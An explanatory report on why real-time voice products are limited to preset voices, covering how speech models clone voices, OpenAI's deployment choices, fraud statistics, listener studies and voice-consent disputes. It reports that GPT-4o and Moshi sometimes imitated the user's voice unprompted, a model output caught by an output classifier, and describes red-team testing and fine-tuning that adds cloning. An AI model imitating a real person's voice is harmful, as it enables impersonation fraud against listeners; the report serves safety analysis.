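# Restricting Real-Time Speech Products to Preset Voices

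## How a speech model can copy a voice, and what a preset restriction does

A preset voice is one that a developer has chosen and fixed in advance. Users can select it but cannot change it into another person's voice. Commercial systems for spoken conversation have mostly offered only preset voices, although their models can often produce many more. This restriction limits voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, lists fraud through impersonation and the spread of false information among the harms that cloning could cause.

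OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to a small set of voices that it made with actors. In July 2026, it kept this policy for the successor model, GPT-Live, which has nine voices in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) states that safeguards prevent the model from imitating a real person. Understanding what such a restriction does and doesn't change requires knowing how these models acquire a voice.

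### How one sample sets the voice

Before 2023, most text-to-speech systems, which are programs that read text aloud, were trained on clean studio recordings, either dozens of hours from one speaker or a few hundred hours from several. When they imitated a speaker outside the training data, the speech sounded much less natural and much less like the speaker. Developers usually addressed this by training the system further on that speaker or by adding specially engineered components.

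VALL-E, a Microsoft model, took another route. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear account of how it clones a voice from a sample. The researchers trained the model on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 speakers. The recordings had no transcripts, so the researchers produced them with a speech recogniser and accepted the errors. An audio codec (a program that compresses sound) turned each recording into discrete codes, with 75 time steps per second and eight codes at each step, each drawn from a list of 1,024. Ten seconds of speech therefore becomes a grid of 750 by 8 numbers. The codes preserve the words, the speaker's identity and the acoustics of the room, and a decoder can turn them back into sound.

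A language model can handle speech in this form much as it handles text. VALL-E estimates p(C | x, S), the probability of a sequence of codes C, where x is the text written as speech sounds and S is the codes of a reference sample (a short recording of the voice to copy). It predicts the first code at each time step in order, estimating p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, S, x). A second network predicts the other seven codes at each step, and also uses the reference sample to keep the speaker's identity consistent.

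Wang and colleagues trained the step-by-step network to predict each code from the text and the earlier codes in the same recording, without marking any stretch of audio as the sample. The speaker normally stays the same throughout a clip, so a good prediction depends on who has been talking so far. After training on thousands of speakers, the network can continue speech in voices that were not in its training data, and any opening stretch of audio acts as a prompt for what follows. To clone a new voice, a user puts three seconds of that person's speech at the front, joins its transcript to the new text, and has the model continue the audio, with no change to the network's weights.

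VALL-E copied the speaker's timbre, the emotion in the sample and the echo of the room. In tests on unfamiliar speakers, it scored 0.93 points higher for resemblance than the best earlier system of its kind.

OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company began developing in late 2022, applies the same principle using a different method. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned from paired audio and transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text, across many voices, accents and speaking styles. To produce speech, it needs a 15-second sample of a voice and the transcript of that sample. Through a process called diffusion, it starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how the person in the sample would say the new words. OpenAI does not fine-tune the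 model (train it further) for individual speakers.

Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, compared copying a voice from a sample to prompt engineering, because the sample steers the model when it is used, as a written prompt steers a text model. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not documented the large body of general speech data behind its model, so this section relies on VALL-E for the finer detail.

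### Three designs for a talking product

Voice Engine reads text aloud, but a product that holds a conversation must do more. OpenAI has built such products in three ways. For voice cloning, the relevant difference is whether the user's voice reaches the component that generates speech.

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system, in which a speech-to-text model transcribed the user, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud. OpenAI now describes the result as slow and stilted, with information lost between the stages. But that loss also helps prevent the system from imitating the user's voice. Only text passes between the stages, so the text-to-speech model never receives the user's audio and can copy only the voice sample its developer supplied.

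GPT-4o replaced the chain with one neural network that processes all inputs and outputs, including audio. It answers in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. It still works in turns, waiting for a silence before it replies, so it can start talking too early when someone pauses to think.

GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it takes in audio continuously while generating its own. Many times a second, it decides whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool. It passes harder questions to a separate text model in the background. OpenAI began selling GPT-Live to developers in September 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes it as a single model that reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together.

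Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, measured how much of the user's identity gets inside two such networks, the research systems Moshi and SALM-Duplex. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed speech, then trained a separate speaker-recognition network to judge from that activity alone whether two recordings came from the same person. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common, and is 50% for guessing.

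For Moshi the rate was 6.4%, close to perfect identification, and it stayed between 5.6% and 7.3% at every network depth the researchers probed. The original SALM-Duplex gave 28.5%. Its audio encoder began as a speech recogniser, which has to keep the words but can discard information about the speaker. When the researchers replaced it with an encoder built to reconstruct sound faithfully, the rate dropped to 11.2%. The choice of encoder therefore strongly affects how much information about the user's identity reaches the network, although even the recogniser-based version passed on a good deal. The test speech was read aloud, not conversational, so the exact figures may not apply to live use.

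A network can encode a user's identity without ever speaking in that user's voice, but one model now contains everything that cloning requires. It generates each sound from what came before, including perhaps minutes of the user's speech, which can act as a long reference sample that nobody meant to supply. In testing, OpenAI saw rare cases where GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) found in *Moshi* that their model sounded more like the other speaker than like itself in 1.3% of the segments they checked from 100 hours of generated conversation. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o cases gives no cause, so linking them to the prompt effect in VALL-E is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

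### Preset voices come from the cloning ability

A product that offers only preset voices can still run on a model that is able to copy other voices. In November 2023 OpenAI released a text-to-speech API, an interface through which other companies' programs can call its Voice Engine model, with six preset voices. Each preset is a clone of a consenting professional voice actor, based on a 15-second sample that OpenAI made with the actor. To clone someone else, one would only have to change the sample.

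GPT-4o follows the same pattern. In its later training, OpenAI put a voice sample in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and taught the model to answer in that voice. The system card describes hostile uses of voice generation, then gives the creation of voices for Advanced Voice Mode as a non-adversarial use of the same capability. In the hostile example, a user uploads a clip of a speaker and asks for a speech in that speaker's voice, but ChatGPT gives users no place to put such a clip.

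OpenAI also still sells voice copying to approved customers. Its developer guide, *Text to speech*, describes custom voices, which are made from a short recording, added for a single customer, and work in the same services as the presets.

A conversational model trained to have one voice, with no slot for a voice sample, can be fine-tuned to copy a voice from a sample. Roy, Raiman and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA did this with Moshi in *PersonaPlex* (2026), starting from its weights and keeping its architecture. They fed a short speech sample into the channel that normally carries the model's own speech, as though the model had already been talking in that voice, and fine-tuned the model on 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue in a wide range of voices. The training took only six hours on eight graphics processors.

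After this training, the similarity between sample and output was 0.57, on a scale where 1 means an identical voiceprint, compared with 0.10 for the original Moshi. Training on a quarter of the data gave 0.54. Three other systems without cloning scored between 0.00 and 0.07 on the same test, so the original Moshi's 0.10 amounts to no cloning. Anyone who has the weights can therefore change a fixed voice into a free choice of voices with an afternoon's computing. This does not prove that Moshi could clone voices before the training, because the new data taught the behaviour directly.

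Older synthesisers, each trained on one speaker's studio recordings, were far less able to copy a stranger's voice. A developer could still use one as the last step in a chain of models, but would lose the fluency that led developers to single-network models. A preset restriction on a modern model controls which voice samples go in and which sounds reach users, but the model keeps its ability to copy voices.

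### Two levels of assessment, and the layers of a restriction

Anyone claiming that a product cannot clone voices therefore needs to say what the assessors examined. A model-level assessment covers only the trained model, while a system-level assessment also covers its interface, filters, monitoring and access rules. The two can produce opposite results for the same product. OpenAI put safeguards on GPT-4o at both levels. It says unintentional voice generation remains a weakness of the model, but rates the remaining risk as minimal because a classifier ends the conversation when the voice departs from the approved one. That rating holds only where the classifier is running.

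OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) also reports a result for the models themselves. Red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, tested the models without system-level protections, starting with a version that had no safety training. Impersonation was one of the categories they covered. OpenAI reports that the models complied with its policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default, which is better news than a filter catching the failures would be. However, the result covers only the testers' attempts, and the card does not give the number of attempts. The technology can evidently copy a voice, since OpenAI takes requests for custom voices on GPT-Live-1, and its developer documentation describes making them from recordings.

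In practice, a restriction consists of several layers. The developer chooses whose voices the product will use and gets those people's agreement. It then trains the model to use those voices. OpenAI, for example, used the selected voices in the ideal answers from which GPT-4o learned. The interface lets users choose a voice from a menu but not submit a sample. An output check uses a separate classifier to compare the generated speech with the approved voice and stops the speech if they don't match. For GPT-4o, this happens while the model is still speaking. Usage rules bind people who have wider access. The partners who tested Voice Engine, for instance, agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. Only training changes the model itself. The other layers depend on the deployment channel, the route by which people reach the model, so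 they may differ between a phone line, an app and a set of downloadable weights.

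## Deciding whether to withhold cloning

Before a developer builds any of those layers, it has to decide who may supply the reference sample. It can keep the model in-house, offer only preset voices based on samples it chooses itself, let selected partners supply samples under contract, or open cloning to anyone with an account. The choice may differ between deployment channels, and OpenAI has taken every option except open cloning.

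### OpenAI's path with Voice Engine

OpenAI kept Voice Engine internal from late 2022 until September 2023. Staff tested it on public and private voice samples, and OpenAI says it used the resulting audio only for those tests and did not train its product models on it. In the summer of 2023 the company began showing the technology to policymakers and discussing the risks with them.

OpenAI added Voice Engine to ChatGPT's Voice Mode in September 2023. It says it launched the model only for this use because the new capabilities also brought new risks. In November it released a text-to-speech API with six preset voices. Developers could use the API to put spoken versions of blog posts on a website, but they could not add new voices.

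Late that year OpenAI started testing the cloning function itself with a small group of partners, and it announced the tests on 29 March 2024. The terms described in OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) banned impersonation, required explicit, informed consent from the original speaker, and barred partners from building ways for individual users to create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio to trace clips back to Voice Engine, and monitored how partners used the model. It believed any broad release should also include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

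OpenAI said the risks were especially pressing in an election year, and that it would preview its voice-cloning technology without releasing it widely. It had applied for a trademark on the name Voice Engine just over a week earlier, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). The company was therefore apparently preparing to expand its voice business while it held back cloning.

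GPT-4o was a different model from Voice Engine, which, as Willison pointed out at the time, was not behind the conversational demonstration OpenAI gave in May 2024. On 7 June, OpenAI nevertheless announced that it would restrict GPT-4o's audio output to preset voices for general release, and called this consistent with its caution over Voice Engine. It added that handling audio directly, as GPT-4o does, brings new risks, particularly in generating voices.

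### What the fraud figures count

Fraud is the harm with the best official figures, and they are smaller than the publicity around voice cloning might suggest. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has only just begun to count AI-related complaints separately. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them for 2025, with losses of $893 million. They made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

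Most of the AI total has little to do with copying the voice of someone the victim knows. Investment scams account for $632 million. In these, criminals use AI to carry on thousands of chats or to fake videos and voices of celebrities endorsing a scheme. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-assisted payment fraud, which usually involves an email that appears to come from an executive. A cloned voice sometimes supports the request, but the FBI does not count those cases separately. The only losses it ties directly to cloning are from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these, well under 1% of the AI total.

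These numbers are certainly too low. A complaint counts as AI-related only if it contains some sign of AI, and the FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. Many people never report a fraud. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for the undercount in an estimate reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation estimated that the true cost of online crime in 2025 was more than seven times the reported figure, and that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. That is also about seven times the FBI's number, so the federation seems to have scaled up the official count rather than measured AI fraud separately. The same multiplier would bring distress scams to about $35 million.

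On present figures, losses from scams that clone a relative's voice are a weak reason to withhold cloning. The FBI did not count AI complaints in earlier years, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A stronger case has to rest on other harms, or on what would happen if cloning became much easier to use.

### Incidents, and the tools behind them

The best-documented incident is a January 2024 robocall in which a copy of President Biden's voice told an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician earned $150 for making the 40-second recording with ElevenLabs, which sells instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the call, was fined $6 million and faced two dozen criminal charges, and the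 telecoms company that carried it was fined $1 million. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that US regulators made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024.

For most other incidents, the public record doesn't identify the tool. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the non-profit Consumer Reports, describes several. The managing director of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary because he thought his boss was on the phone. A school athletic director in Maryland reportedly faked a recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor work. News reports described the software in each case, but Brookman doesn't name the product in either.

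Consumer Reports also asked the public about calls from people who sounded like relatives, and many replied that the voice matched exactly. One former law-enforcement officer with more than 60 years' experience fell for a caller who sounded like his nephew. These accounts show how convincing the calls were, but nobody analysed the audio. The "grandparent scam" is older than voice cloning, and a frightened listener on a poor line can mistake an ordinary impostor for family.

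Brookman concludes that in the vast majority of cases scammers use commercially available tools, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building their own. That is plausible and consistent with the New Hampshire call, but so few tools are named in the record that it remains a general impression.

Attacks on bank security are different because the clone has to fool a machine. Some banks identify customers on the phone by comparing the caller's voice with a stored one. Tang and Groh (2026) argue in *VIPBench* that a system trained only on records of who was speaking would probably accept clones as the customer, including clones that a person would hear as somebody else. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) makes the underlying point that a voice can sound convincingly like someone without having come from that person. When OpenAI announced the Voice Engine preview, its first recommendation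 to society was to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts.

The FBI's figures have no category for criminals who defeat a voice check. They include $360 million in losses from account takeovers, but in those cases the criminal deceives the customer by posing as the bank's support staff. No official loss figure therefore supports the argument against voice authentication, which depends instead on how the checks work.

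### What listeners can hear

When the target is a person, success depends on whether that person accepts the voice. Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from each speaker's answers to just two prompts. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. The median listener said yes 100% of the time for two real clips of one person, 83% when one of the clips was a clone, and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

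A second group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better on longer clips, which matters because the average clip lasted only about five seconds.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared voice clones with generic AI voices. ElevenLabs generated the generic voices to match a gender, age and accent, without copying a particular person. Listeners judged the generic voices to be human about 40% of the time. They judged clones to be human 58% of the time in one experiment and 70% in another, compared with 62% and 72% for genuine recordings. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every clip, which may have made the real speakers sound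 less human than usual.

OpenAI made its presets from recordings of actors, so in that respect they are probably closer to clones than to generic voices. Restricting a product to presets controls whose voice people hear, but it doesn't help them notice that a machine is speaking.

Tang and Groh ran the largest of these studies, with 1,290 listeners and nearly 125,000 judgments on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners heard a clone and a real recording as the same person in 59% of responses. This is well below Barrington's 83%, but Tang and Groh's listeners also matched two real recordings of one person only 69% of the time, perhaps because the clips came from separate interviews and podcasts. They wrongly matched two different people 26% of the time. The rate for clones was therefore about three-quarters of the way from the rate for different people to the rate for the same person.

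The clones also varied considerably in quality. For about a quarter of them, most listeners thought they were hearing a different person. An impostor preparing a recording can generate several versions and keep the best, so the average understates how convincing the result can be.

The cues people use to tell human voices from AI are easy to fake. In a small experiment built around phone scams in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), most listeners took six of eight AI clips for human and five of eight human clips for AI. They trusted pauses and sounds like "umm", which the researchers had added to some of the AI clips, and distrusted voices that seemed too smooth. Teaching people what to listen for helps only modestly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

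All these experiments differ from a call to a grandparent. Most of the listeners were judging strangers, or public figures they couldn't name, and people recognise familiar voices better. But volunteers in an experiment are calm and have been asked to pay attention. One grandmother in New York told Consumer Reports that a caller sounded exactly like her grandson. She knew it wasn't him because her grandson calls her Gramma Beth and had no reason to be in New Jersey, where the caller claimed to have had an accident.

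### If other companies sell it anyway

The obvious objection to OpenAI's policy is that it leaves nearly all of this possible. Several start-ups already sold voice cloning when OpenAI announced its preview, and Slator names ElevenLabs, Papercup, Deepdub and Respeecher among those working on it. People with some technical skill can also download speech models and run them without going through a company. If a fraudster who can't use ChatGPT just goes to another website, withholding cloning deprives OpenAI's own customers of the feature and protects almost nobody.

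Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, using six free or cheap products. They succeeded easily with four, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only required them to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase first. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the researchers thought Descript's check was also easy to get round.

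Consumer Reports announced the results in March 2025 in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which called for stronger enforcement of existing consumer law. The organisation chose the six companies to cover a range of practices, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole market. The result does show that anyone OpenAI refused in early 2025 could have gone to another company.

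The harm a company prevents by withholding cloning is roughly M × (1 − s) × h, where M is the number of people who would misuse the feature if the company offered it, s is the share of them who would switch to another tool without it, and h is the average harm each of the others would have done. People who raise the objection are claiming that s is close to 1, which would make the harm prevented close to zero however large M is. Defenders of the policy can respond with arguments about each of the three quantities.

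M could be very large for OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. The figure overstates the audience for generated speech, since dictation only turns speech into text, and it doesn't measure how many users would want to impersonate anyone. Still, if even one in 100,000 of those users abused a cloning feature (an invented rate, for illustration), that would be 1,500 people.

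Whether people who want to misuse cloning would go elsewhere probably depends on who they are. A $5 subscription and a tick box will hardly stop a professional fraudster. Someone acting on a grudge or a whim might give up if they had to find a specialist service, but they wouldn't have to look for a cloning button in ChatGPT, an app they already use. The athletic director in Maryland was presumably not a professional and is the sort of person a little extra effort might deter, but he reportedly found a tool anyway.

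A full release of Voice Engine might have made cloning cheaper as well as easier to find. Slator cites an estimate of about $1 per hour of speech, less than some competitors charged.

Brookman's remark about commercial tools also bears on s. If free downloadable software were just as convenient, criminals would have less reason to use company websites, where they leave an account and perhaps a payment record. Their preference for commercial services suggests that convenience matters. This is mainly a reason for all the commercial services to tighten their rules together, since criminals could still use the other websites if OpenAI acted alone. Claburn, writing in The Register, reports that the Consumer Reports reviewer accepted that open-source cloning complicates matters but still thought it was worth pressing the companies.

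The reply about real-time conversation concerns h, the harm that each misuser can do. The New Hampshire call was a fixed recording, which can't answer questions. Criminals already have software that changes a speaker's voice during a live call, and Brookman says that groups overseas use it in romance scams and other frauds against Americans. Each of those conversations still requires a human speaker. A conversational model with a cloned voice could conduct many calls at once without one.

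Brookman cites research in which generative AI cut the cost of a personalised scam email from $4.60 to 12 cents. There is no comparable figure for phone calls in these sources, but labour is a large part of the cost of any scam that depends on long conversations.

This was a stronger reason to restrict GPT-4o in 2024 than it is to restrict GPT-Live now. In 2024, anyone could already chain a chatbot to a cloning service, though with the delays of a cascaded system. NVIDIA's researchers have since added cloning to a full-duplex model. OpenAI's lead in quality may still matter, but it is a difference of degree.

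Delaying the release of voice cloning can be worthwhile even if others eventually release it, provided that institutions use the time. OpenAI made this part of its case in March 2024, when it called for banks to stop using voice authentication, for better public education, and for faster work on tracing where audio comes from. Regulators had already acted on robocalls by then. In July 2026, OpenAI extended its provenance tools by adding watermarks to supported audio from GPT-Live and letting developers check files for them. These watermarks cannot identify clones from companies that don't use them.

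Banks seem to have moved more slowly. In November 2026, more than two and a half years after OpenAI's appeal, Tang and Groh still describe voice authentication as widely used to secure financial accounts. Perhaps the delay would have achieved more with a deadline. A bank has little reason to replace a working system because one developer is withholding voice cloning, particularly while ElevenLabs and others offer it.

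### People who need a particular voice

Most people who talk to ChatGPT lose little by being limited to preset voices, because the voice belongs to the assistant. The restriction matters much more when the synthetic voice is supposed to be the user's own.

The clearest example comes from OpenAI's own preview of Voice Engine. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, used it for a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour. They rebuilt her voice from the soundtrack of a video she had made for a school project. Another partner, Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities, used Voice Engine to offer non-verbal users distinctive voices that didn't sound robotic and to let multilingual users keep the same voice in each language.

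Well-made presets would not fully replace cloning. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) explains that listeners readily infer race, gender and region from a synthetic voice, and judge the speaker's warmth and competence accordingly. A person who depends on such a voice faces those judgments all day. A voice that sounds neutral and clear to strangers may still not feel like the user's own. Ordinary quality tests won't reveal this, because the listeners rate the voices of people they don't know.

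Other partners had less at stake, but they also wanted voices that the presets could not provide. The video company HeyGen translated speakers' words into other languages while keeping their own voices. Age of Learning, an education company, wanted a wider range of voices for children.

The safeguards cause some of this loss, which would remain if a company offered cloning more widely. Consumer Reports recommends that speakers prove their consent by recording a unique script. That works against a stranger with a stolen clip, but a patient who can no longer speak cannot record the script and may have only an old video. The preview avoided this problem by putting doctors in charge. But OpenAI barred partners from letting individual users make their own voices, so people in the same position could get help only through a participating organisation.

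The availability of substitutes weakens this complaint as well. If criminals can easily buy cloning from another company, so can most patients, which means OpenAI's restriction both prevents less fraud and does less harm to legitimate users. But switching supplier may be harder for a disabled user, who needs a voice that works every day inside a communication device, than for a scammer, who needs one that will pass for a few minutes. Selected partnerships suit disabled users fairly well, as long as there are enough of them.

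### Evidence that would settle it

The dispute is mostly about s, which nobody has measured. The simplest improvement would be for police and regulators to record which tool made the voice in each case. The FBI's published figures group complaints by type of crime and by whether AI was involved, but not by product. Investigators can sometimes identify the tool from the audio alone. The security company Pindrop, for example, announced which speech engine had produced the fake Biden call in the same month the call was made.

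A few hundred such cases would be enough to see how fraud changes when a service changes its rules. If ElevenLabs and the other three companies replaced their tick boxes with real consent checks and cloning fraud then fell, that would show that restraint by commercial firms works and that OpenAI's policy is at least part of something useful. If there were just as many cases but criminals were now using downloaded models, the objection would be largely right. The best test of OpenAI's policy alone would be to release cloning in some countries before others, though a company seems unlikely to agree to run that experiment on the public.

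OpenAI could inform this decision by publishing evidence it probably already has. Its two 2024 accounts of the Voice Engine preview describe the partners and the rules but omit the number of breaches and refused requests. A low rate of abuse among approved partners would support approving more of them, but it would reveal little about how much abuse to expect if cloning were open to everyone, because OpenAI chose those partners for being trustworthy.

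The decision also needs figures on how the restriction affects people who want a personal voice. Hospitals and disability organisations could report how many people asked for one, how many got one from any supplier, and how long they waited. If nearly all of them find a good voice elsewhere, OpenAI can keep its restriction with little harm to them. Long waits would be a reason to open more partnerships, even if the fraud figures never settle the argument about substitutes.

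## Choosing the preset voices and securing consent

A developer that reserves voice cloning for itself still has to supply preset voices, and OpenAI's presets are all based on real speakers. A speaker's voice may be used to talk to millions of strangers about subjects the speaker has never considered. The developer needs the speaker's permission, on terms that will still make sense when the next model is released. It also has to consider whether listeners will think the voice belongs to someone else, because that person could object even if the speaker consented.

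### Casting, pay and later models

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) describes one casting process. Early in 2023, the company worked with independent casting directors and producers to write criteria for the voices, which were to be warm, approachable, timeless and easy to listen to. The criteria also favored actors who had diverse backgrounds or spoke several languages. The call for talent went out on 10 May. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, the flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45.

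More than 400 voice and screen actors applied in under a week, each recording a script of ChatGPT answers. The casting team shortlisted 14 and presented its favourites from that list to OpenAI. OpenAI chose five voices and named them Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July, and ChatGPT began using their voices on 25 September 2023.

Before the actors committed, OpenAI discussed the technology's capabilities, risks and safeguards with each of them. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, told the Post that she played the actors a sample AI version of their own voice and gave them a chance to back out. This seems sensible, since actors can't learn from a contract clause what it is like to hear themselves say something they never said.

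OpenAI says, without giving figures, that it pays each actor above top-of-market rates and will keep paying for as long as its products use the voice. *Greene v. Google* (2026), a complaint Boies Schiller Flexner wrote for the radio host David Greene, says media personalities usually negotiate a fee based on their name and brand value, where the voice will appear, and for how long. They may receive upfront fees, royalties, residuals or a combination. This arrangement is harder to apply to a preset voice, because a model can produce any amount of speech from one set of recordings. OpenAI's continuing payments reflect how long a voice stays in service, though perhaps not how much people use it.

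Consent to reuse in later models is harder to settle in advance. The 2023 recordings were for a system that read written replies aloud. The actors later did additional work for audio research and for GPT-4o's voice capabilities, so OpenAI went back to them at least once. In July 2026, OpenAI remastered ChatGPT's nine voices for GPT-Live. At most four of the nine can date from the first casting, because OpenAI had already withdrawn Sky. OpenAI didn't state in the announcement whether the remastering needed new recordings or new consent.

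An actor who agreed to let a product read out answers in their voice has not obviously agreed to let it say "mhmm" while someone is talking, interrupt people, or translate live. A contract can deal with this by covering one named model and requiring fresh agreement for the next, which gives the actor more control. It can instead describe the permitted uses and let the developer change the underlying technology, which is easier for the developer but depends on a description written before anyone knows what the next model can do. For nonunion actors, the individual contract presumably has to set all of these terms, because no union agreement covers them.

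### The dispute over Sky

Many people thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. On 11 September 2023, two weeks before the voices launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to her about becoming a sixth voice for ChatGPT. In the statement that Android Authority published, Johansson recalled Altman saying that her voice would comfort people and could help them feel at ease with AI. She declined a week later.

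Altman contacted her team again on 10 May 2024 to ask if she would reconsider. Three days later OpenAI introduced GPT-4o with demonstrations that used Sky, and Altman posted only the word "her" on social media.

Johansson said she was shocked and angry that Altman would pursue a voice so close to hers that her closest friends and news outlets couldn't tell the difference. She took his post as a hint that the resemblance was deliberate. Fortune (2024) reported that her lawyers sent two letters to OpenAI and Altman. The lawyers wanted the company to explain exactly how it had made the voice, according to *Statement from Scarlett Johansson on OpenAI's use of the Sky*, a forum post that reproduces her account.

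OpenAI began talking to Johansson's team on 15 May and paused Sky on 19 May. It denied that Sky imitated Johansson and said the voice belonged to a different professional actress speaking naturally. It would not name the actress, to protect her privacy. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had cast the actress before anyone approached Johansson, and he apologised to Johansson for not communicating better.

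The casting records support OpenAI on the main point. The Post examined documents and recordings, interviewed people involved, and found that OpenAI had hired the Sky actress months before Altman contacted Johansson. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in brief recordings of her first voice test. Jang said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, made the casting decisions alone, and that Altman was travelling for much of the process.

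Much of this evidence came from OpenAI or from people it had hired, and the agent spoke anonymously. Even so, the early recordings are difficult to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI built Sky from Johansson's films, or hired an imitator after she refused. But they don't explain why Altman approached her again just before the launch. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain this second approach if the case went to court.

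At NPR's request, speech researchers at Arizona State University compared Johansson's voice with Sky. *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (NPR, 2024) reports that her voice was closer to Sky than those of 98% of about 600 professional actresses. That leaves roughly a dozen actresses who were at least as close, and the software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar. Some actresses would rank in the top 2% for any voice, so the ranking can't show that OpenAI was aiming at Johansson. Another analyst found no match between the two voices, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024).

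Sky had been available in ChatGPT for almost eight months without causing much trouble, but it caused a great deal with GPT-4o. Johansson also dates the remarks from her friends and family to GPT-4o. The new model's livelier delivery may have brought out a likeness that the old voice mode had hidden, or Altman's post may have led people to listen for her.

Some users thought OpenAI had given in too easily. Fortune reported that Ben Parry, an AI researcher outside the company, argued on OpenAI's forum that removing a voice over a remote resemblance could encourage others to demand the same on subjective grounds. He had a point, particularly given the effect on the actress, who had done nothing wrong. She said the backlash sometimes felt personal because it was just her natural voice, and people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

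### Legal rights in the sound of a voice

Copyright can protect a recording of someone speaking, but not the voice itself. In the United States, people who object to an imitation mostly rely on the right of publicity, which lets a person control the commercial use of their identity. This right comes from state law, and National Law Review notes that not every state has it.

The leading case on imitation is Midler v. Ford Motor Co., from 1988. Ford had a licence to use a song but could not get the singer Bette Midler to perform it in an advertisement, so another singer recorded it with instructions to sound as much like her as possible. A federal appeals court sided with Midler. In 2024, Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, compared Johansson's situation to Midler's and thought Johansson might have a strong case. The casting records weaken that case, since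 Midler's imitator had instructions to copy her and the Sky actress apparently had none. Humphrey expected a jury would also have to decide whether people could identify Sky's voice as Johansson's.

David Greene's case against Google is testing how far Midler reaches. Greene presented *Morning Edition* on NPR, the US public radio network, for nearly a decade. Google's NotebookLM turns users' documents into a podcast with two artificial presenters, and Greene says the male one has his sound, cadence and mannerisms. Users can't supply a voice sample for that presenter, so the complaint is about a preset. Google calls the allegations baseless and says it based the voice on a professional actor it hired and paid, according to The Washington Post's *He spent decades perfecting his voice. Now he says Google stole it*.

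Greene's complaint quotes a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who thought the voice sounded "eerily like" him. It also cites a voice-recognition company's confidence rating of 53–60% that Google had trained the software on his voice. The company's scale runs from −100% to 100%, and it treats anything above 50% as relatively high. The company found little or no similarity between the artificial host and other NPR presenters.

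This score is reasonable evidence that the voice resembles Greene's, but poor evidence that it was trained on his. A hired actor who happened to sound like Greene could produce the same score, and the comparison group was only a handful of NPR colleagues. NPR's test of Sky used about 600 voices and found similar ones among several celebrities who had nothing to do with the product. A similar search here would show how unusual Greene's score is.

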